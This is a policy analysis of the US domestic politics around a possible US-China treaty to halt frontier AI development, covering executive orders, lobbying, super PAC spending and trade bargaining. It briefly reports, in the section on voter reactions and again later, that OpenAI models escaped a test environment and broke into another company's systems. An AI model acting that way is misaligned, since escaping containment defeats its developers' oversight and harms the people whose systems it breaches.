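A president could remove most of the legal obstacles to admitting a Chinese inspector, but probably wouldn't want to while federal policy is to beat China to the most advanced AI. Trump did not invent that aim. Congress made American leadership in AI research a purpose of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and in October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum calling for the United States to lead the world in developing "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Trump has since promised to win the race, without those qualifiers.

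### The race in official documents

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on his first day back in office. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he replaced it with the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This executive order, which does not mention China, made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so, and told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

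The goal of winning the AI race appears in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025. The plan lists more than 90 federal actions. It opens by comparing the AI race to the space race and says "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win" (quoted in Asia Times). The plan told the budget office to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and the Commerce Department's testing centre to check adversaries' models for back doors, as Dille reported in MeriTalk. One heading under its diplomatic aims is "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". A halt treaty would put China at the head of a new governance body, so it would directly contradict the plan.

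The space race is an odd precedent for refusing all limits on AI. In January 1967, two and a half years before the first Moon landing, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Senate approved it 88–0. Both countries kept racing. Trump could likewise accept some limits on AI without giving up the race, but a halt would end it.

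In December 2025 Trump ordered federal action against state AI laws. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and again names no country. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list would lose some federal broadband money. The order also told Trump's advisers to draft a bill replacing conflicting state laws with a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

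Trump signed the order on voluntary testing on 2 June 2026, without a ceremony. He had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but refused hours beforehand, telling reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) adds that David Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser, reportedly raised concerns. The earlier draft would have let the government examine new models for up to 90 days, while the signed version allows 30.

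Under that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have hacking abilities dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies test for this with classified benchmarks, and companies may volunteer their models before release. The order rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence. It mentions adversaries only as thieves of American technology and does not name China. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq (2026) called the order a "notable departure" for an administration that had resisted anything likely to slow AI. Even so, testing models for hacking ability is much less restrictive than forbidding their training.

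### Three months of statements

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked AI companies to slow down. When reporters asked Trump about the idea the next day, he said "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that", but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the worry and concluded that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). In a social media post that followed, he called the existential threat a "hoax" and said the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a "high IQ", according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). He also claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies in that post, so he was not promising to leave them alone.

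At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that he also likened people who fear AI to people who warned about global warming. Two days later, before meeting Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Xi, standing beside him that day, said the technology must always remain under human control. Roytburg notes that Bessent had meanwhile proposed the channel for reporting AI incidents that the White House announced after the summit.

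On 26 September Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He said he "would rather not integrate" American and Chinese efforts because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He was blunter than before about working with China: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also quotes a line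 of the accord that allows for writing its steps into law "over time". Trump also opposed joint work that day because it could give away American secrets, according to *特朗普泼脏水* (观察者网, 2026), a hostile Chinese article that draws on the South China Morning Post.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting there, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But he also said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details. The Trump administration had tightened limits on chip sales to China just before the talks, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

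These remarks don't quite show a gradual softening from "hoax" to "joint guardrails" over about two months, since Trump had allowed that guardrails were possible before he called the threat a hoax. He also uses the word "guardrail" for almost anything. On 24 September he wrote that "our guardrail is the DOJ", meaning the Justice Department. The government has become more willing to talk to China and to look at models before release. But Trump has not changed his position on whether companies may keep building more capable models, which is the only question a halt treaty would settle.

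Trump's wording has varied, but he nearly always gives the same reason for rejecting limits, which is that the United States is ahead. Taken literally, that reasoning rules out an agreement except possibly at rough parity, because a country that is ahead gains nothing by stopping and one that is behind will want to catch up first. The United States accepted the SALT I freeze in 1972, after the Soviet Union had overtaken it in land-based missile launchers. If Trump came to believe that China had drawn level, his main objection would weaken, though he might just as easily decide to spend more. His worry about secrets would remain either way.

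### Would voters punish a reversal?

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the support a leader loses at home by going back on a public commitment. James Fearon set out the idea in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model, two governments confront each other, and at every moment each can attack, back down or let the crisis continue. The longer a leader keeps up the confrontation in public, the more that leader will lose by retreating. Eventually the leader would lose more by retreating than by going to war, and will no longer back down. The rival government can see this happening, which is why a public threat may convince it when a private one would not.

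Fearon had no direct evidence that voters behave this way. Michael Tomz tested this in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), an experiment on more than a thousand American adults. Everyone read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some then read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president had threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, but roughly half of respondents disapproved of the president after the empty threat, compared with a third when the president had stayed out, a gap of about 16 percentage points. The gap was larger when the president had gone further before backing down, for example by sending troops to the region.

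In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz gave Americans a similar story about a president who abandons a threat, but varied the explanation. When the president said that new information had changed the decision, respondents imposed a substantially smaller penalty. The president's party and the reaction in Congress, which the experiment also varied, mattered less than the explanation. So a leader who reverses course can fairly easily reduce the penalty, provided people accept that the information is new.

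The penalty may be even smaller outside a survey. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued in 2016 that Tomz's comparison also includes disapproval of making the threat at all, so the penalty for inconsistency alone is smaller than 16 points. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard studied real crises and found in 2011 that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to trap themselves, and that the public cares more about the policy than about the president's consistency.

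Trump's promise to win the AI race fits Snyder and Borghard's account well. It is clear whether a leader has carried out a threat to expel an invading army, but nobody has defined winning the AI race, so Trump could say that the United States had won and that China had agreed to stop while behind. He has reversed himself on Chinese technology before. In August 2020 he ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business, but in 2024 he campaigned on saving TikTok and won. The case is limited evidence, since millions of Americans liked TikTok and the reversal gave them what they wanted.

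The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so any loss of support from reversing the policy would fall mainly on other Republicans, and it might be small. In a *New York Times*/Siena University poll in September 2026, 61 per cent of likely voters opposed building data centres for AI. These voters may still want the US to stay ahead of China, but they are unlikely to desert a president for building fewer data centres.

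Trump would find it harder than the imaginary president in the experiment to justify a reversal by citing new information. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Trump called the danger a hoax two months later, so he could not credibly present that episode as news. He would need to cite a later event or something that had been secret, which the NSA's classified tests might provide. But Democrats and Republican rivals would ask to see the results, whereas nobody in the experiment challenged the president's account. Many Americans remember the intelligence on Iraqi weapons in 2003 and might doubt a decision based on evidence they could not see.

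Audience costs could also help a treaty once a president had signed one. If Trump announced a halt on television and called it a victory, abandoning it would hurt him politically, and Chinese leaders would have slightly more reason to trust him.

### What a signature cannot undo

A president can revoke an executive order in a day. Biden's 2023 order on AI safety lasted less than fifteen months. He signed another, on AI infrastructure, six days before he left office, and Trump revoked it that July, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Trump or a successor could also revoke the three orders on the AI race. The Action Plan and the accord with the six companies have no legal force.

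Undoing the policies made under an order takes longer than revoking it. In January 2025 Trump had to have agencies review more than a year of Biden's AI policies one by one, and he gave the budget office 60 days to rewrite just two memoranda. A president reversing the race policy would face a similar job, including releasing states from deals made under the December order. That order lets agencies give states grants on the condition that they make a binding promise not to enforce their AI laws while the money lasts.

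Financial support is harder to reverse. Another order of July 2025 offers loans, grants and tax incentives for data centres, as ExecutiveGov reported. The government can usually cancel a contract, but it must pay for work already done. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 stops a president from simply refusing to spend money that Congress has appropriated. Only Congress can change the 2025 tax law, which lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including servers, in the first year. A halt would not require the government to reverse all this, since data centres could go on running existing models. The difficulty is political, because companies and their lenders made plans on the assumption that the government wanted more computing power, and they would press for compensation or delay.

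How officials would respond is the least predictable part of a reversal. A president can dismiss political appointees, but a halt would depend on civil servants at the Commerce Department, the NSA and elsewhere who have spent years helping American AI expand. The Commerce Department would face the most awkward change, because it promotes exports of American AI and would probably have to enforce the halt.

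Richard Nixon reversed US policy on biological weapons without needing a vote in Congress. He announced on 25 November 1969 that the country would give them up, and he extended the decision to toxins the following February. The army took until 1973 to finish destroying its stocks. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church learned that CIA scientists had ignored the order and kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a laboratory. They kept it less to defy Nixon than because it had been difficult to make, and a research team told to delete an unreleased model could easily keep it for the same reason.

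## How do AI companies influence what Washington can agree to?

AI companies have more ways than civil servants to resist a halt. They lobby Congress, pay for election advertising, supply advisers to the White House and account for a large share of American investment. They also disagree with one another, and in autumn 2026 several of their leaders asked for AI development to slow down, though none asked for a treaty to halt it.

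### Lobbyists and advisers

Companies must disclose their federal lobbying spending every quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the July to September quarter, more than any other big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

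The newer companies are catching up with the older ones in lobbying spending. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, close to their usual amounts, while Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its to $2.22 million, according to *Financial Times* figures summarised by the Norwegian site digi.no. Published totals vary, so the trend is more reliable than any single amount. The filings list the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took.

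Several of Trump's advisers come from the AI industry. David Sacks kept his position at a venture capital firm while advising Trump on AI. Sriram Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with large stakes in AI. Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, came from Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. They understand the technology better than most officials, but a president who asked them about a halt would be consulting people whose former colleagues stood to lose a great deal of money.

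### The 2026 elections

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections, as long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks.

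Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a nonprofit affiliated with Public First, according to the radio station WYSU. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the Public First network $1 million.

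Meta put $65 million into four of its own committees, which backed candidates of both parties, particularly in states considering AI laws or limits on data centres. It then took back $25 million in July and August, according to a *New York Times* report described in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). Meta called the refunds "adjustments" without explaining them.

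The two networks spent the most on a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman running for Congress, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of large AI models. By Sledge's count, the networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, 42 per cent of the $50.7 million they put into all the primaries. Leading the Future spent about $8 million of that on attacks. It helped to defeat Bores, who finished second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, then promised to pursue the same AI agenda (Fortune, 2026).

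In the general election, Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Graham might have lost anyway, since Democrats took the Senate that year. But voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

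Super PACs also work by intimidating lawmakers, so election results show only part of their influence. The cryptocurrency industry set the pattern in 2024, when it spent heavily to defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, and took credit for his loss. Brown ran again in 2026 and won, although the industry spent $64 million against him. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that much of these committees' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that this fear should now fade. It could return quickly, since the AI super PAC Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and its donors could easily give more.

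In 2026 the two networks fought each other over safety rules, not a treaty. A halt would threaten the main business of donors on both sides, so a senator who supported one might face opposition from both networks.

### The economic stake

Investment in AI is large enough to affect national growth. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated in 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 per cent of the American economy but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth in the first half of that year. The figure overstates the effect, because companies import much of the equipment and imports do not count towards American output. Shareholders also depend on AI companies, and in late 2025 Nvidia alone made up about 8 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies in which many pension funds invest.

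Data centres could keep running existing models under a halt, but companies would lose a main reason to build larger data centres. Share prices would probably fall as soon as investors took the negotiations seriously, long before any Senate vote. Trump has changed course under this kind of pressure before. In April 2025 he suspended most of his new tariffs a week after announcing them, when share and bond prices had dropped sharply.

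People who live near data centres often see things differently, because the sites employ many workers during construction but few afterwards, and neighbours worry about electricity bills. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win key races. Such opposition could make a halt easier to defend in a campaign, though voters who object to a nearby data centre may have no view about superintelligence.

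### The argument from China

In May 2023 Altman suggested to a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most capable AI models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the American lead. In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said China would win the AI race, a prediction he soon softened. He also complained that American states might produce 50 sets of rules, while China subsidised its companies' electricity.

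Candidates have also used the argument. Before the Texas primaries in March 2026, the Republican arm of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a lawyer running for Congress, that appealed to voters' wish to defeat China. Gober won the nomination, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Trump gave a similar reason in May when he refused to sign the first draft of his order on testing AI models.

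All of these examples concern rules that would bind only Americans. The argument has less force against a halt treaty, which would stop Chinese developers too. Opponents of a treaty would therefore have to argue that China would cheat, or that the United States should keep its lead. Those claims are harder to fit into a 30-second advertisement, but a hostile senator could make both in a hearing.

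### Why the companies disagree about China

Nvidia wants to sell chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that Chinese developers who rely on American chips help keep American technology dominant, and that export controls mainly help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Anthropic takes the opposite view in an essay on American and Chinese AI in 2028. The company considers computing power the main American advantage and wants the government to avoid helping China catch up. Each position fits the company's commercial interests, since Nvidia earns money from each chip it sells abroad and Anthropic competes with the models that Chinese firms train on those chips.

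The companies also differ over open-weight models. Nvidia publishes some and sells chips to people who run them, so it gains when they spread. Anthropic sells access to closed models. A commentary in the Washington Examiner accuses Amodei of seeking safety rules that would shut out open competitors, and quotes a critic who summarizes his position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition." A halt would hurt open-weight developers in a particular way, because no government could recall a model that thousands of people had already copied, and inspectors would struggle to stop those people training it further.

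Nvidia's past year shows how far access to a president can help a company. On 3 December 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and then Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. He argued against the GAIN AI Act, which congressional negotiators dropped from the defence bill days later. On 3 December 2026, Huang testified under oath before the same committee because lawmakers were investigating smuggling and his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at a Singapore company. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. He testified that he had not believed she had such ties and had never given her confidential information.

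House members questioned Jensen Huang for more than 11 hours two days before the Senate hearing. Tim Scott, the Senate committee's Republican chair, opened the hearing by warning that "profit will never come before patriotism", according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Huang admitted the smuggling but said the company had obeyed the law. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, pointed out that Jensen Huang had been seeing Alice Huang while lobbying Congress, according to a transcript from the newsletter Decoding Fox News. Scott endorsed the year's three chip export bills the same day.

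Huang still had the president's support. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump called him twice during his brief absence from the company in November, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. That support did not stop congressional leaders from agreeing to put the three bills in the defence bill. Nvidia would need both the president and Congress on its side to sell freely to China, but either one would be enough to prevent a treaty if they disagreed about a halt.

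### The calls to slow down

Employees acted first, in July 2026, when more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a research group in Washington. They believed that AI was close to doing all of its own research and development, and that governments should be able to slow the process if it became dangerous, but they did not yet ask for a slowdown.

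Altman had said much the same after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems that summer. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. But Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

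Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman matched the pledge on evaluators within hours. Parekh (2026) notes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Elon Musk and the head of Google DeepMind also responded favourably, while Huang had come out against a slowdown two days earlier. On 15 September, according to Constantin, Altman wrote that pacing is not stopping and that OpenAI would not wait for Congress.

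On 18 September, chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Competitors who agree to restrict what they sell can break American antitrust law even when they mean well. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver. Uncertainty about the law discourages companies from cooperating on safety, according to an analysis in Lawfare. The suit gives companies a legal reason to prefer a binding rule to a voluntary one, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy.

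On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only when safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring AI ability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied that companies could easily game this measure, but he offered to collaborate.

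### Would they accept a binding treaty?

AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down rather than that everyone race, but each does best if it races while the others slow down. Every company would still have a reason to break a promise to slow down, but an enforced rule can solve this problem, so a company that sincerely wanted to slow down should want one.

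Anthropic has come closest to accepting that conclusion. In an essay that Lawfare quotes, the company said it expected to slow or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A halt treaty would supply that verification. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He wants American law to require audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improving AI. He also wants safety talks with China while the United States keeps its export controls.

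Chinese leaders might object to that last combination, but American senators would probably find it easier to support than a halt. No major AI company has endorsed anything like the training cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. OpenAI's proposal is much looser because it depends on companies agreeing among themselves. On present evidence, these companies might back a treaty that slowed frontier AI development but would fight one that stopped it.

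The political scientist Dave Karpf points out that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, his company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and for that reason opposes letting the industry regulate itself. According to Fortune, David Sacks has mocked Amodei's ideas as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which established companies write rules that only they can afford to follow.

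Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in a post that the newsletter The Code archived. He wrote that Anthropic tries to support rules that burden the largest developers and spare smaller ones, and that the California safety law it backed exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. This answers the concern about start-ups better than it answers Karpf's objection, because a speed limit on all the leading companies would preserve the order they were in when it began. The leader would still give something up, because it would sell its next model later. Supporters of a treaty can ask the companies to endorse a specific bill with penalties and see which ones do, without having to settle anyone's motives.

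### Does lobbying change outcomes?

It is hard to prove that lobbying money changes policy. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 policy disputes in Washington. The side with more money did not reliably win, partly because money was usually spread across both sides. Defenders of the status quo had the advantage, and in most of the disputes policy had not changed four years later. AI companies would be defending the status quo in a fight over a halt to AI development, so they would need to win far less than they do when they want a new law.

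Their record on AI fits this pattern. In 2025 several large companies and investors wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. The defeat of the GAIN AI Act that December is better evidence of influence, but Sacks also worked against it, so nobody can tell how much Huang's visit mattered. When Congress took up similar restrictions in 2026, after months of reports about smuggling, Nvidia's opposition was not enough.

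AI companies did badly when senators had to vote in public on something unpopular, and better when negotiators could drop a measure in private. The Senate must vote publicly to consent to a treaty, which ought to help supporters of a halt. But the companies would have had a chance to influence the treaty long before that vote, while officials were still deciding whether to open talks and what to ask for.

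## What else gets traded when Washington and Beijing bargain over AI?

The officials who would open talks on a halt already bargain with China over tariffs, soybeans, rare-earth minerals, computer chips and Taiwan. Since 2025, Trump and Xi have often made agreement on one issue depend on concessions on another, a practice called linkage, but neither has publicly offered anything in return for a limit on AI development.

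### What each side gave and got

Trump and Xi met four times between October 2025 and November 2026. In the table below, the terms for Busan, South Korea, come from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), and those for Beijing from its *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The results, and much of the Shenzhen entry, come from AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report. The table also includes two deals over Nvidia chips that the governments handled outside the summits.

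| Date | Occasion | What Washington gave | What Beijing gave | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | H20 chip arrangement | Permission to sell Nvidia's H20, which it had restricted in April, for 15 per cent of the revenue | Easier exports of rare-earth magnets | Chinese officials discouraged purchases, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October |
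| 30 October 2025 | Busan | A tariff cut of 10 percentage points and a one-year suspension of a new export control rule | Suspension of its new rare-earth controls, 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year until 2028, and curbs on fentanyl chemicals | Soybean purchases were on track for 2026, but rare-earth shipments stayed far below earlier levels |
| December 2025–May 2026 | H200 approval | Permission for about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, for 25 per cent of the revenue | No announced concession | Almost no chips arrived |
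| 14–15 May 2026 | Beijing | An invitation to Washington and a share in new boards on trade and investment | An order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year of farm goods on top of soybeans, and access for beef and poultry | By November China had bought only a fraction of the extra farm goods |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | A state visit, an extension of the trade truce, an AI dialogue and an incident channel | The same extension, dialogue and channel | The truce now runs to 10 January 2027 |
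| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | A statement that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence | No specific concession | The two sides promised an "action plan" without details, and new American chip limits took effect the same day |

The H200 licences limit Nvidia to sending China half as many chips as it sells in the United States, require a US-based laboratory to check every shipment, and make buyers promise not to use the chips for military purposes, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. No chips had reached the licensed buyers when Trump left Beijing in May. By July very few had been delivered, according to a US trade official, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking the chips, as Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

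Chinese leaders probably want their companies to buy from Huawei instead, and they have reason to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Trump therefore got very few sales, even though he was criticized for selling advanced chips to China. Chuck Schumer, for example, called the sales a threat to the American lead.

The administration's share of the revenue is legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging a fee for a licence. The administration therefore routes H200 chips through the United States for testing and collects its 25 per cent as an import duty. If the ten companies bought their full allowance at roughly $30,000 a chip, the government would collect about $5.6 billion. That would give the Treasury, which also leads the AI talks, a financial interest in selling China more computing power.

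Three weeks before the Busan summit, China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. At the summit, it agreed to suspend them. In return, the Trump administration suspended, for at least a year, a national security rule extending American export restrictions from listed Chinese companies to the subsidiaries they own. Chinese negotiators could reasonably conclude that enough pressure will get the United States to bargain over its technology controls, and they might bring that expectation to talks on an AI halt.

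China is deliberately slow to deliver what it promises. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters that the Chinese had learned to fulfil their side "step by step", so that they would have something left to withhold if Washington turned tougher. That approach works for soybeans, but a halt treaty would need China to declare its large clusters of chips within a few months, and American senators would read a partial declaration as cheating.

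### What the two governments agreed on AI

The only AI arrangements that both governments have announced date from the Washington summit, where they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called it an AI dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two governments promised to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

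Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel. Neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account belonging to China's state broadcaster, gives some idea of what Beijing would like to discuss. It suggested that the two governments first define a major risk together, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what to do if one of them failed to report. The commentary also proposed bringing in other countries. A shared definition of loss of control would be useful groundwork for a halt treaty, whose supporters need both governments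 to agree that the danger exists.

A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman said the US and China had held a first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The leaders later announced a standing version of the dialogue, whose next session was due in November. On 24 November the Chinese business outlet Caixin, introducing a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still listed the session as due that month. By early December neither government seems to have announced that it took place.

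The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen is even less well documented. AsiaOne reported that he counted it among the trip's main achievements. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked only that AI "always remains under human control", without mentioning armed forces. By contrast, both governments had put the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons in writing.

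Neither government has published any commitment to limit training, admit inspectors or count chips. Trump's "joint guardrails" don't appear in any published text either. When reporters asked him in May what guardrails he and Xi had discussed, he replied "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time".

Where the two governments discuss AI may matter as much as what they have agreed. According to the Chinese Commerce Ministry, the September session took place within the trade consultations, so a collapse of the truce in January could end the AI talks too. The new Board of Trade covers only "non-sensitive goods". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, that phrase leaves chips, AI, Taiwan and export controls "outside the room". Officials can therefore use the Board to discuss beef, but they have no regular forum for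 discussing the chips they would have to count under a halt.

### What Beijing could ask for

Xi wants a predictable relationship in which Washington does not get in the way of China's rise, while Trump wants China to buy more American goods, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. If Trump asked Xi for an AI halt, Xi could ask for concessions on Taiwan policy, tariffs or chips in return.

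The concessions Xi seeks most often concern Taiwan. At Shenzhen he told Trump to "do the right thing" on the island, and by Xinhua's account Trump answered that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Earlier presidents used the same words. Chinese officials would prefer an American president to say that he "opposes" independence, because that would put Washington on Beijing's side.

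Limiting arms sales to Taiwan would be a more valuable concession, but American law makes it hard to trade. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, by 339 votes to 50 in the House and 85 to 4 in the Senate, after President Carter moved American recognition from Taipei to Beijing. The act commits the United States to supplying the weapons Taiwan needs to defend itself, though not to defending Taiwan. It tells the president and Congress to decide which weapons those are based "solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan". A president who withheld missiles to get an AI treaty would be basing the decision on something other than Taiwan's needs. Courts would almost certainly stay out of such a dispute, so the act works mainly as a standard that members of Congress can accuse a president of breaking.

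President Reagan gave Taiwan the Six Assurances in 1982, when he was about to sign a communiqué with China saying that the United States intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. He privately told Taiwan's leaders that, among other things, he had not set a date for ending the sales or agreed to consult Beijing about them. The assurances are not law, though both houses of Congress endorsed them in a 2016 resolution. Trump came close to abandoning the promise not to consult Beijing when he described the sales as a bargaining chip in May.

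Trump approved about $11 billion of arms for Taiwan in December 2025, then delayed a further package worth about $14 billion. The delay benefited Beijing without producing any text that senators could vote against. If Trump announced an AI agreement while the package was still on hold, critics would assume he had traded one for the other, and he would find it hard to prove otherwise.

Tariffs would be easier to concede because few senators regard them as a matter of security. But Trump has fewer to offer than he did. At Busan he cut tariffs he had imposed under an emergency powers law, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that this law does not authorise tariffs. He can still impose them under other trade laws, but most of these require an investigation first or limit how long the tariffs can last.

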